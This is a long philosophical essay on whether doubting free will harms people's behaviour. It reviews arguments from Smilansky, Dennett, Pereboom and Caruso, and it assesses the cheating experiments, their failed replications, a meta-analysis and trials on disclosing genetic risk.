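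In *Free Will, Fundamental Dualism, and the Centrality Of Illusion*, Smilansky says that widespread disbelief in libertarian free will would be "dire and destructive", so that illusion is "morally necessary". As Caruso and colleagues explain, he thinks most people believe that moral responsibility requires libertarian free will and that just reward and punishment require moral responsibility. In his view, many would suffer acute distress if they found out that there was no such free will, and their morality would be in danger, so people who already know the truth should keep it to themselves. He still presents this idea as one of the main parts of his position in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*.

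Smilansky thinks the sceptics are largely right, so he avoids the mistake of inferring that scepticism is false from its bad effects. But his argument depends on most people being implicit libertarians about free will. Dennett's *Reflections on Sam Harris' "Free Will"* (2017) cites an early survey by Nahmias and colleagues in which 60 to 80% of participants gave answers that fit compatibilism. Later surveys have been less clear, but if many people already care mainly about whether someone acted on purpose and without coercion, they have less to lose than Smilansky fears.

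Tom Clark replies in *Is Free Will a Necessary Fiction?* that systematic deception about free will is neither possible, necessary nor desirable. Smilansky could object to the word "deception", because leaving people's beliefs alone is not lying to them. But it seems too late to leave those beliefs alone, since Sapolsky's book is in the shops and Caruso and colleagues mention headlines such as "Free will is an illusion". When a child or student asks whether free will exists, a teacher who shares Smilansky's view has to lie, change the subject or tell the truth.

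Smilansky's own life also counts slightly against his argument. He and other philosophers have lived with this knowledge for decades without becoming criminals. They are hardly typical, but one way they differ from the general public is that they have had time to work out what follows from it. If that is what protects them, explaining these implications better might protect other people too.

Thomas Nadelhoffer uses the name disillusionism for the opposite policy, in which philosophers and psychologists correct the public's mistaken beliefs about free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its supporters think that these beliefs encourage revenge, hatred and intolerance. If they are right, Smilansky's policy also harms people, such as a prisoner who gets a longer sentence because of other people's illusions and gains nothing from them.

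### Dennett's neurosurgeon

Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known compatibilists, imagined a patient whose neurosurgeon implants a device in his brain to control his obsessive-compulsive disorder. As he leaves hospital, she tells him that her team will also monitor and control everything he does from now on, and that he will feel as if he has free will, but it will be an illusion. She is joking, and the device only treats his disorder, but he believes her. He becomes careless, self-indulgent and aggressive, and ends up in court, where he says he isn't responsible because the surgeons control him. The neurosurgeon admits that she was only playing with his mind.

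Dennett thinks the neurosurgeon has done something terrible, and that scientists who tell the public that free will is an illusion risk doing the same on a larger scale. She does seem to have harmed her patient, but she told him both that he had no free will and that a team of experts was running his life. The second claim gives him a reason to be careless, just as a driver who hears that the car will brake by itself has a reason to stop watching the road. If something goes wrong, the patient can assume that the team either wanted it to or will put it right.

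Suppose she had said instead that his decisions, like everyone else's, have causes that go back to before he was born. He might have found this depressing, but he wouldn't have concluded that someone else was looking after his life. Or suppose she had said that if he hurt someone, he wouldn't deserve to suffer for it in the basic sense. That could weaken his guilt, but he would still have injured someone and could still go to prison.

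So the story is a good argument against telling people that they are puppets. Some scientists do say this, and Dennett's complaint against them is fair. It is much less clear that the story counts against sceptics who explain that people deliberate, choose and affect what happens. Caruso makes a similar point in *Free Will Skepticism and Its Implications* about the best-known experiments, in which people cheated more after reading an attack on free will. He thinks the text may have given them the impression that their beliefs and choices had no effects. He quotes Clark, who thinks people become demoralised because they infer that they can't be effective agents without ultimate control.

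Dennett doesn't rely on harm to show that free will exists. In *My brain made me do it* (2011), he says that the scientists' claim "would be bad news if true" but rests on misrepresentation and misinterpretation. Coyne doubts that the case for free will is separate from the worry about harm. In *Dennett tries to save free will, fails* (2015), a reply to the neurosurgeon story on Why Evolution Is True, he argues that fear of the consequences drives compatibilism. In *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (2025), he calls the appeal to good behaviour the "little people's argument" and compares it to the idea that religion is good for society even though there is no God. He reports that Dennett denied making the argument, but says he has found it in Dennett's writings.

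Even if Coyne is right about Dennett's motives, they are not evidence that compatibilism is false. People can want something to be true and also have good reasons to believe it. Coyne's charge is only a reason to check the arguments carefully, and so are the bad effects of scepticism.

### The optimists

Many sceptics expect scepticism to do more good than harm. Dennett partly agrees, since he thinks belief in absolute responsibility does harm and praises Harris for attacking it. But he wants to keep a more modest responsibility that still justifies praise, blame and punishment. Pereboom (2017), in *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism*, agrees that we shape and control our actions in many ways even if determinism is true, but asks whether the punishments Dennett calls deserved are really just incentives. He argues that if we keep a practice because of its good effects, those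 effects justify it, and we shouldn't say that people deserve it.

Whether doubting free will does harm is important because good effects can justify a practice, though they can't make a claim true. For example, an office may have a good reason to fine people who take other people's lunches, but that isn't a reason to think the lunch thief deserves to lose money.

Pereboom proposes a kind of blame without desert, which he understands as moral protest. The owner of the lunch can tell the thief that he did wrong, ask why he did it and expect an apology. The protest protects other people's lunches and may repair the relationship and improve the thief. Pereboom would replace resentment with disappointment, sorrow and a determination to stop the behaviour, because he thinks anger often provokes resistance instead of reconciliation. The thief can also feel deep sorrow about what he did and decide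 to change without feeling the kind of guilt that implies he deserves to suffer.

Bruce Waller thinks that deserving blame would require a godlike power to make ourselves from scratch. But he says people can still have "take-charge responsibility", which they value and enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who agrees to organise a conference. She has to invite the speakers and book the rooms, and if she doesn't, nobody else will. If a snowstorm ruins the event, she doesn't deserve blame. A sceptic says she doesn't deserve blame even if it fails because she was lazy, but she was still in charge of it.

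Caruso argues that belief in free will has a "dark side" because people use it to justify harsh punishment and inequality. People who think everyone gets what they deserve can easily conclude that the poor deserve to be poor. The encyclopedia reports that people who believe more strongly in a just world tend to blame victims for their misfortunes. People could be wrongly blamed in this way even if they do have free will, because a free person can still be poor through bad luck.

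Caruso also compares present fears about doubting free will with the old fear that society would collapse if people stopped believing in God. He cites studies in which more religious countries and American states had higher rates of murder and violent crime. The old prediction has done badly, since many societies have become much more secular without collapsing. The comparisons of countries and states are weaker evidence, because poverty may make places both more religious and more violent. If so, they don't show what would happen if a particular person stopped believing. Losing belief in free will might also affect people differently from losing belief in God.

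Scepticism about free will may not transform people's feelings. The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that if we gave up resentment and gratitude altogether, we would treat people as objects to be managed, which would destroy personal relationships. Pereboom answers that most of what we value in these attitudes can survive. We can be thankful to a small child for a kindness without thinking that the child deserves credit. But someone whose partner has betrayed them will probably be furious whatever they think about free will. Shaun Nichols distinguishes immediate reactions like this from the attitudes people take after reflection, and sceptics mainly hope to change the second kind. Someone could be furious and still decide that the fury doesn't justify revenge.

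Waller thinks people's commitment to moral responsibility is much stronger than any of the arguments for it, according to Syndicate's *The Stubborn System of Moral Responsibility*. If he is right, a book is unlikely to remove that belief, so both hopes and fears about scepticism may be exaggerated. Some experiments do suggest benefits. Rationale describes two in which arguments against free will reduced hatred and shame and increased forgiveness.

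### From "nobody deserves blame" to "nobody's effort matters"

The journalist Oliver Burkeman reports in *The clockwork universe* that the philosopher Galen Strawson, a free will sceptic, and several other scholars have received accusing messages from strangers. One wrote, "you told me I had no control", and blamed them for the loss of a partner, a son, a job and a home. We can't tell from the message what caused these losses, and someone in despair might seize on a philosophical idea that had little to do with their despair. But it is natural, and dangerous, to misunderstand scepticism as the claim that people have no control.

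Someone might move in small steps from doubting free will to giving up. Suppose a student believes that nobody deserves blame or praise. She infers that she won't deserve credit if she passes her exam, then that passing won't really be her doing, and then that her work makes no difference and she may as well stop studying.

Her mistake comes after the point about credit. She will pass because she worked, whether or not she deserves praise for being a hard worker. If she stops, she is likely to fail, and she won't become a doctor. Sam Harris, whose book *Free Will* defends scepticism about free will, points out in a passage quoted by Brain Pickings (2016) that doing nothing is also a choice and affects what happens next. He adds that losing his belief in free will made him feel freer, not fatalistic, because his fears and neuroses seemed less permanent.

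People can slide in a similar way from "nobody deserves blame" to "nothing is wrong". Peter van Inwagen mentions a philosopher who had denied moral responsibility in a paper but said, when someone stole his books, "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thinks this was inconsistent. The encyclopedia gives the sceptics' reply, using the example of a serial killer with a degenerative brain disease. We can think his murders were terrible while accepting he wasn't to blame. If so, the theft could be shoddy even if the thief didn't deserve to suffer for it.

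If the student studies partly to deserve people's admiration, scepticism about free will takes that reason away. She may have enough other reasons, such as wanting to treat patients, enjoying the subject and needing a salary. Pereboom would also keep praise, as a way of celebrating what people do well and encouraging more of it. But someone who cared about little except deserving admiration might well try less hard, and her reasoning wouldn't be mistaken. Optimists can reasonably say that such cases are rare, but they can't prove it by logic.

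### Using both arguments at once

People sometimes tell determinists both that determinism would make advice pointless and that talking about determinism makes people behave badly. The argument that advice would be pointless assumes that if the past settles what people will do, nothing anyone tells them makes a difference. But if hearing scepticism about free will makes people cheat, then what they hear does make a difference, and hearing something else can make them behave better. So a determinist who accepts that sceptical books do harm has to reject the argument that advice is pointless.

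The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other. A libertarian could say that determinism is false and that doubting free will does harm in our world, where people respond to messages because they have free will, but that messages would be pointless in a deterministic world. The libertarian then has to explain why messages could only work on undetermined minds. If scepticism harms people by giving them an excuse that they then act on, it is hard to see which part of this process requires indeterminism. The patient in Dennett's story behaves badly because he believes the neurosurgeon, and he could believe her just as easily in a deterministic world.

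Alexander argues both that deliberation would achieve nothing if fate settled everything and that believing in fate makes people lazy. He stays consistent by counting the laziness as a loss only if the belief is false. If we accept Hildebrandt's point that a child can drown because of someone's laziness even in a deterministic world, we also accept that beliefs make a difference in such a world.

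But determinists can also use the argument from harm. The smoker can believe that earlier causes determine everything she says and still decide not to discuss free will with a severely depressed friend, because of what it might do to him. She can also choose her words more carefully with everyone else. She has no reason to tell people that they have no control over their lives, since she doesn't believe it, and if Dennett and Clark are right, hearing that claim is what harms people.

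## Experiments on people whose belief in free will is weakened

The idea that doubting free will makes people behave badly owes much of its influence to two experiments that the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler described in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008). By 2020 other academics had cited the paper 850 times, and newspapers and magazines such as The Guardian and The Atlantic had written about it, as Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) note in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*

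### Two cheating experiments

The first experiment had 30 participants, all undergraduates. Some read a passage from *The Astonishing Hypothesis* in which the Nobel Prize-winning scientist Francis Crick claims that most scientists now consider free will an illusion. The others read a passage about consciousness from the same book, which didn't mention free will. Everyone then filled in questionnaires about their mood and their belief in free will.

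The students then did 20 mental arithmetic problems, such as 1 + 8 + 18 − 12 + 19 − 7 + 17 − 2 + 8 − 4. The experimenter said that because of a fault in the program, the answer would appear on the screen while they were still working unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter also said that nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but that they should try to solve the problems honestly. In fact the computer counted the presses. Students who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear on 14.0 of the 20 problems on average, and the others on 9.7. The first group also reported weaker belief in free will (13.6 against 16.8 on the questionnaire), but their mood was no different. Once Vohs and Schooler accounted for how strongly each student believed in free will, the passage the student had read no longer predicted how often they let the answer appear.

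Doing nothing counts as cheating in this task, so Vohs and Schooler pointed out that the passage might have made students passive rather than dishonest. In their other experiment, students had to do something to cheat. They recruited 122 undergraduates and had usable data from 119. Students in the three main groups spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements. One group's statements supported determinism, including one that "we are biological computers" programmed by the environment. Another group's supported free will, and the third group read neutral facts about things like sugar cane.

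The students then had 15 minutes to solve 15 problems from practice papers for a graduate entrance exam, with $1 promised for each correct answer. The experimenter said she had forgotten a meeting and told them to mark their own work, take their money from an envelope of dollar coins and shred their answer sheets. In two other groups the experimenter marked the work, so nobody could cheat. One of these groups had also read the determinism statements, to check whether the statements made people better at the problems.

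Students who had read the determinism statements and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups, which didn't differ from each other. The statements in favour of free will strengthened students' belief in it but didn't make them take less than students who had read about sugar cane.

Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each session of two to five people had taken. They assigned everyone in a session the average amount, so one or two people might have done all the cheating in that session. The published analysis then treated the 119 students as separate observations. A corrected version, which Vohs and Schooler posted on the website of Vohs's university, has only 72 observations, apparently because it counts each self-paying session once. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large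 would turn up less than 5% of the time if the statements had no effect. For the comparison of all five groups, the p-value rose from below 0.01 in the published paper to 0.068 in the corrected version. For the comparison between the determinism group and the other four, it is still below 0.05, at 0.01. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.01 for the arithmetic experiment, but the averages and spreads it gives imply a p-value of about 0.02.

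Vohs and Schooler cautioned that they had measured only minor cheating, that their results had no bearing on whether free will exists, and that belief in determinism might also make people more compassionate and less keen on retribution. They suggested that doubting free will might give people an excuse, or might leave them thinking "why bother?" The second effect would be more worrying for someone trying to change a habit.

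### Aggression, helping and work

Other psychologists soon reported similar effects. According to Nadelhoffer and colleagues' summary, Roy Baumeister and two co-authors found in 2009 that disbelief in free will made people more aggressive and less willing to help strangers. Later experiments linked doubts about free will to more conformity and less gratitude, but also to less support for retributive punishment, which free will sceptics would count as a benefit.

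Tyler Stillman and colleagues reported in 2010 that employees who believed more strongly in free will got better ratings from their supervisors. But they measured existing beliefs and didn't try to change them. People whose efforts have usually succeeded may believe in free will for that reason, and conscientious people may be more attracted to the idea.

Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2014) tested effort more directly in *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*. In one experiment, 63 people read an article for or against free will, or an unrelated essay, and then tried not to think about a purple elephant. Readers of the sceptical article were no worse at this than readers of the one supporting free will. In another, 60 people did sums and could stop whenever they liked. Those who had read the sceptical article didn't give up sooner, but they took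 longer to get a similar number of right answers. With about 20 people per text, chance could easily produce or hide such a difference.

### Failed replications

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the arithmetic experiment for a large project that tested 100 published psychology findings and reproduced about 41% of them. They found no effect on cheating. A defender of the original could say that Crick's passage is hard to follow and that the questionnaire about free will was unreliable. Buttrick and colleagues (2020) tested this objection in *Many Labs 5* with 621 participants, randomly assigning some to a close copy of the experiment and others to a version with an easier text and a better questionnaire.

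The changes made no difference. In the two versions combined, the sceptical text hardly affected belief in free will, and it raised cheating by 0.076 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.22. The difference in the original experiment was 0.88 standard deviations. Participants with weaker belief in free will weren't more likely to cheat either. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three failed replications, but two of them are from this project.

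Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies online with American participants. In three of them, people worked on 15 reasoning and verbal problems with pencil and paper, then saw the answers and reported how many they had got right, so they could exaggerate undetected.

| Study | Participants | Sceptical text | Belief in free will | Correct answers claimed after sceptical text | Correct answers claimed after neutral text |
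|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 15 statements, 30 seconds each | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| 2 | 283 | Crick's passage | No significant change | 9.52 | 10.34 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick's passage | No significant change | 9.78 | 10.08 |
| 4 | 804 | 15 statements, one minute each | Slightly weaker | Not measured | Not measured |
| 5 | 982 | 15 statements | Slightly weaker | 9.88 | 10.11 |

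People who had read a sceptical text claimed slightly fewer correct answers each time, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Study 5 is the most informative because its statements did weaken belief in free will. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 fewer claimed answers to 0.19 more, so any increase in cheating the statements caused on this task was probably less than a fifth of a problem per person.

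The online task was less tempting than the original. Vohs and Schooler's students could take a dollar for every answer they claimed, whereas in the online studies the ten highest scorers won $10 each. Doubting free will might give people an excuse to cheat, but an excuse makes little difference if they have little reason to cheat. The researchers also didn't know any group's true scores, so we can't tell how much people exaggerated. Online participants may also pay less attention, although the researchers excluded those who failed an attention check. Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply that most people who come across attacks on free will read them on a computer at home.

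### Pooling 145 experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into a single estimate. The first comprehensive one on this subject appeared in 2022, with Schooler among its seven authors. It covers 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, and tests whether the texts change what people believe and have any other effects.

On average, the sceptical texts and videos lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. A fall of 0.29 would move someone from the 50th percentile of belief in free will to about the 39th. The fall was 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured larger effects. The unpublished effect is still clearly greater than zero.

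The researchers first combined 23 experiments on antisocial or unhelpful conduct, including cheating, prejudice and unwillingness to help. Texts sceptical of free will made such conduct worse by 0.33 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.55. The large effects came mostly from small experiments, and the large experiments tended to find no effect, which weakens the support this average would otherwise give Vohs and Schooler.

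This pattern can arise even if the texts have no effect. Suppose many researchers each compare two groups of 15 people. Some will find a large difference by chance. With groups this small, a difference has to be about 0.75 standard deviations to count as statistically significant, whereas with 200 people per group 0.2 is enough. If journals prefer significant results and researchers don't publish the others, nearly all the published small studies will show large effects.

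To correct for this, the researchers estimated what an experiment with unlimited participants would find. They fitted a line relating the size of each effect to its standard error, which measures how imprecise the result is, and followed the line down to a standard error of zero. If experiments with 15 people per group found an average effect of 0.9 and those with 200 per group found 0.1, their standard errors would be about 0.37 and 0.10, and the line would reach about −0.2 at a standard error of zero. When the correction reversed an effect's sign, the researchers reported the corrected effect as zero. They also repeated the calculation with the square of the standard error, which corrects less strongly when there is a real effect. For antisocial behaviour, both methods gave 0.00.

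The correction could be too severe if small experiments find larger effects for a good reason, such as more attentive participants. A check that doesn't depend on the line is to look at the unpublished experiments alone, where the effect on antisocial behaviour was 0.15 and not statistically significant. Many experiments may also have failed because their texts didn't change anyone's mind, but the effect on antisocial behaviour was slightly smaller in experiments whose texts had clearly changed beliefs (0.30) than in the rest (0.37).

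They also analysed three outcomes separately. Before correction, the sceptical texts raised cheating by 0.39 and conformity by 0.26, and lowered punishment by 0.15, but each confidence interval included zero. After correction, all three effects were zero. These corrected figures are based on only eight experiments on cheating, six on conformity and nine on punishment, so they are much less secure than the one for antisocial behaviour as a whole.

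Another test covered 49 statistically significant findings, on outcomes ranging from gratitude to brain activity. If an effect is real, very small p-values should be more common than values just under 0.05, but these p-values were spread almost evenly. There was weak evidence that at least one of the effects was real, and this evidence disappeared when the researchers removed the most significant result. The test also didn't show that the effects were absent.

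The researchers conclude that people's beliefs about free will can shift, but that there is insufficient evidence that this affects behaviour. They think attacks on free will may influence society less than people have assumed. They also mention a recent finding that professional judges' beliefs changed after reading a text attacking free will, while their judgments stayed the same. But they stress that a single short text is a weak test, since people may meet the same message many times in real life.

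According to earlier research that they cite, programmes to change behaviour affect what people do only about half as much as they affect what people intend. If something similar holds here, a shift of 0.29 in belief might produce a shift of about 0.15 in behaviour, and a two-group experiment would need about 1,500 people to detect that reliably. Few of the experiments were nearly that large. A small effect on cheating could therefore exist, but Vohs and Schooler's experiment, with 30 students, would have been very unlikely to detect it, and the difference of 0.88 they found is hard to believe.

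### What the participants read

Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret, because the texts don't present the view that philosophers like Pereboom defend. Schooler and colleagues acknowledge that the usual texts combine determinism with the reduction of people to molecules, the predictability of behaviour, hints of fatalism and the idea that conscious experience is irrelevant. They found it harder to weaken belief in free will with texts that made fewer of these claims. Nadelhoffer and colleagues describe the Crick passage as an argument for something like the view that consciousness has no effects. A reader who accepts that view has a reason to think that their conscious decisions don't affect what they do, which is a stronger claim than that choices have causes.

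One of the more effective texts for weakening belief in free will came from a newspaper article by Jerry Coyne about New Year's resolutions, which told readers that "you'll have no choice about whether you keep them". Coyne may mean only that earlier causes settle whether people keep their resolutions, but a reader could easily take him to mean that trying is pointless. Schooler and colleagues gave 223 people one of three articles and asked them to rate the statement "I have free will" from 0 to 100. The average rating was 84 among those who read that neuroscientists had discovered how free will works, 74 among those who read that they had found it to be an illusion, and 63 among those who read Coyne's article.

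Caruso and Clark suspect that people misbehave because they end up thinking their choices have no effects. The experiments neither confirm nor rule this out. Vohs and Schooler's texts didn't change answers to questions about fate, while the meta-analysis found a slight rise in belief in fate (0.13) across 13 experiments. But questions about fate may not detect the belief Caruso and Clark describe, since someone can reject fate and still think their decisions don't matter.

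What people mean by "free will" matters too. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and concluded that ordinary people, especially educated Americans, mostly understand free will as the ability to choose in line with their goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free of constraints. It found inconclusive evidence on whether people think free will also requires indeterminism. However, Schooler and colleagues found that 79% of 330 people agreed that free will is the ability to choose differently even if everything leading up to the choice were the same, so some people probably mean both abilities.

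If Lam and Yeung are right, the sentence "free will is an illusion" is likely to mislead. A sceptic who writes it is talking about blame and praise, but a smoker may take it to mean that she can't act on her wish to quit. Believing this false claim could well discourage her, but the discouragement would come from the misunderstanding.

The experiments are also very short. Working through fifteen statements takes a quarter of an hour, and the effect on belief was about half as large when measured after another task (0.21) as when measured straight away (0.38). Most participants still believe in free will afterwards, with slightly more doubt than usual. In Nadelhoffer and colleagues' fourth study, people given the sceptical statements rated "I have free will" at 73 out of 100 on average, against 83 for the others. Such participants are very different from people who have thought about the arguments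 for years and worked out how to live with the conclusion.

Studies of people's existing beliefs come closer than experiments to measuring the effects of settled scepticism about free will. Nadelhoffer and colleagues cite Damien Crone and Neil Levy, who found no link between how strongly people believe in free will and how morally they behave. But such studies can't show what would happen if the same people changed their minds. Lam and Yeung note that the long-term effects of manipulating belief in free will are still unknown.

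### Genetic risk and the effort to change

Cheating at sums is a poor guide to whether people give up trying to quit smoking or lose weight. Research on genetic risk is more relevant, because doctors tell the participants that something they can't change makes a disease more likely. Hearing this might motivate them to protect themselves, or make them feel that they can't affect the outcome.

Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, found both predictions in the literature, along with a third, that the information would have very little effect. They combined 18 trials in which some adults received an estimate of their disease risk based on their DNA, and others received an estimate based on things like family history or no estimate. They excluded diseases such as Huntington's, for which no known action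 reduces the risk and resignation might be reasonable.

| Behaviour | Trials | Participants | Effect of DNA-based risk estimates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations | −0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.08 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, and there was no sign of increased depression or anxiety. Smokers who learned from a test that they carried a risky gene variant were no less likely to quit than those who learned that they didn't. Their odds of quitting were 1.26 times as high, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.97.

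The smoking result doesn't rule out a discouraging effect, because its confidence interval is wide. If 10% of smokers would quit without a DNA test, the interval runs from about 6.5% to 13% quitting with one, so testing could discourage a good number of smokers or encourage a similar number. Hollands and colleagues also judged the evidence to be mostly of low quality, and nearly all the trials of smoking and exercise relied on self-reports. The exercise results are more precise and make a large discouraging effect unlikely.

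Later trials give no sign of fatalism either. In a pilot trial of 200 patients, *Behavioral and psychological impact of genome sequencing* (2021), 48% of those who received their genome results and a family history review reported healthier behaviour six months later, compared with 36% of those who received only the review. That difference could be chance (p = 0.104). But among those who had their genome sequenced, the odds of reporting a change rose by 52% with each high-risk result, the opposite of what we would expect if the results made people fatalistic. Patients reported their own behaviour, and the researchers describe their analyses as exploratory. In the melanoma trial *Impact of personal genomic risk information on melanoma prevention behaviors* (2021), people who received a personal risk estimate based on many genes had fewer sunburns afterwards.

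The review *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* describes a trial that measured movement with accelerometers instead of questionnaires and found no change after people learned their genetic risk. It adds that findings of no effect are evidence against the common fear that genetic feedback makes people defeatist.

The comparison with free will has limits. Telling a smoker that she carries a risky gene doesn't tell her that her choices have causes, and she can accept it without doubting that she is free. But the trials do test an assumption often made in the practical-consequences argument, that people give up easily once they learn that causes outside their control affect their lives. Participants could still reduce their risk through their behaviour, and most seem to have kept that in mind.

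A different kind of message does seem to reduce effort. Vohs and Schooler describe a 1998 study by Mueller and Dweck in which ten-year-olds did well on a task. Some were told they had succeeded because they were intelligent, and others because they had worked hard. All of them then failed at a much harder task. On a third task, the children praised for intelligence tried less hard and enjoyed it less than the others. Mueller and Dweck thought these children had concluded that success on hard problems was beyond them, which is fatalism about a particular ability. A determinist, like anyone else, can tell children that hard work improves results.

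### What to tell the smoker

The practical-consequences argument has two psychological premises. There is good evidence for the first, that sceptical messages weaken belief in free will, though the effect of a single text is small and seems to fade quickly. The best evidence once appeared to support the second, that weaker belief leads to worse behaviour or less effort, but it no longer does. So the experiments give her brother little reason to object if she sends him an article by a sceptic, and an editor little reason to refuse to publish it.

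Smilansky's fear is harder to test, because nobody has studied a society where most people have permanently stopped believing in libertarian free will. The failed replications count against one reason for his fear, the idea that even a brief encounter with scepticism weakens people's morals. They don't show that years of scepticism would be harmless, or that they would bring the compassion Caruso and Pereboom hope for. Supporters of scepticism should be equally cautious about the experiments that seem to favour them, since the meta-analysis found no reliable effect on punishment either.

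A more modest form of the argument is only that people shouldn't tell the smoker that she has no control or that her decisions make no difference. We can't tell from the existing studies how much harm such wording does, because they rarely test it separately from the rest of the sceptical message.

A better study would separate them. Researchers could recruit smokers who want to quit and randomly assign them to one of three short courses. One would explain scepticism carefully, including why decisions still have effects. Another would present people as puppets of their genes and brains, and the third would be about something unrelated. The researchers would then ask participants whether they have free will and whether their decisions affect what they do. Six months later, breath tests would show who had stopped smoking.

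The study would have to be large. If 10% of smokers quit after the unrelated course and scepticism reduced this to 8%, the researchers would need about 3,200 smokers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to publish their plan in advance and report the results whatever they were. Researchers have set up randomised studies of this kind before. *Study Profile of the Iwate PGS Assessment and Risk Communication (PARC) Study* describes how Japanese researchers recruited 2,088 workers, randomly chose which of them would receive a report on their genetic risk of stroke, and planned follow-up surveys of their health behaviour.

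If the puppet course discouraged smokers and the careful course didn't, that would support Dennett's complaint about careless scientists, but the complaint wouldn't apply to sceptics who explain themselves properly. If both courses discouraged smokers equally, even though people on the careful course understood that their decisions matter, scepticism itself would probably be the cause, and sceptics would have a reason to think harder about when and how to discuss it.
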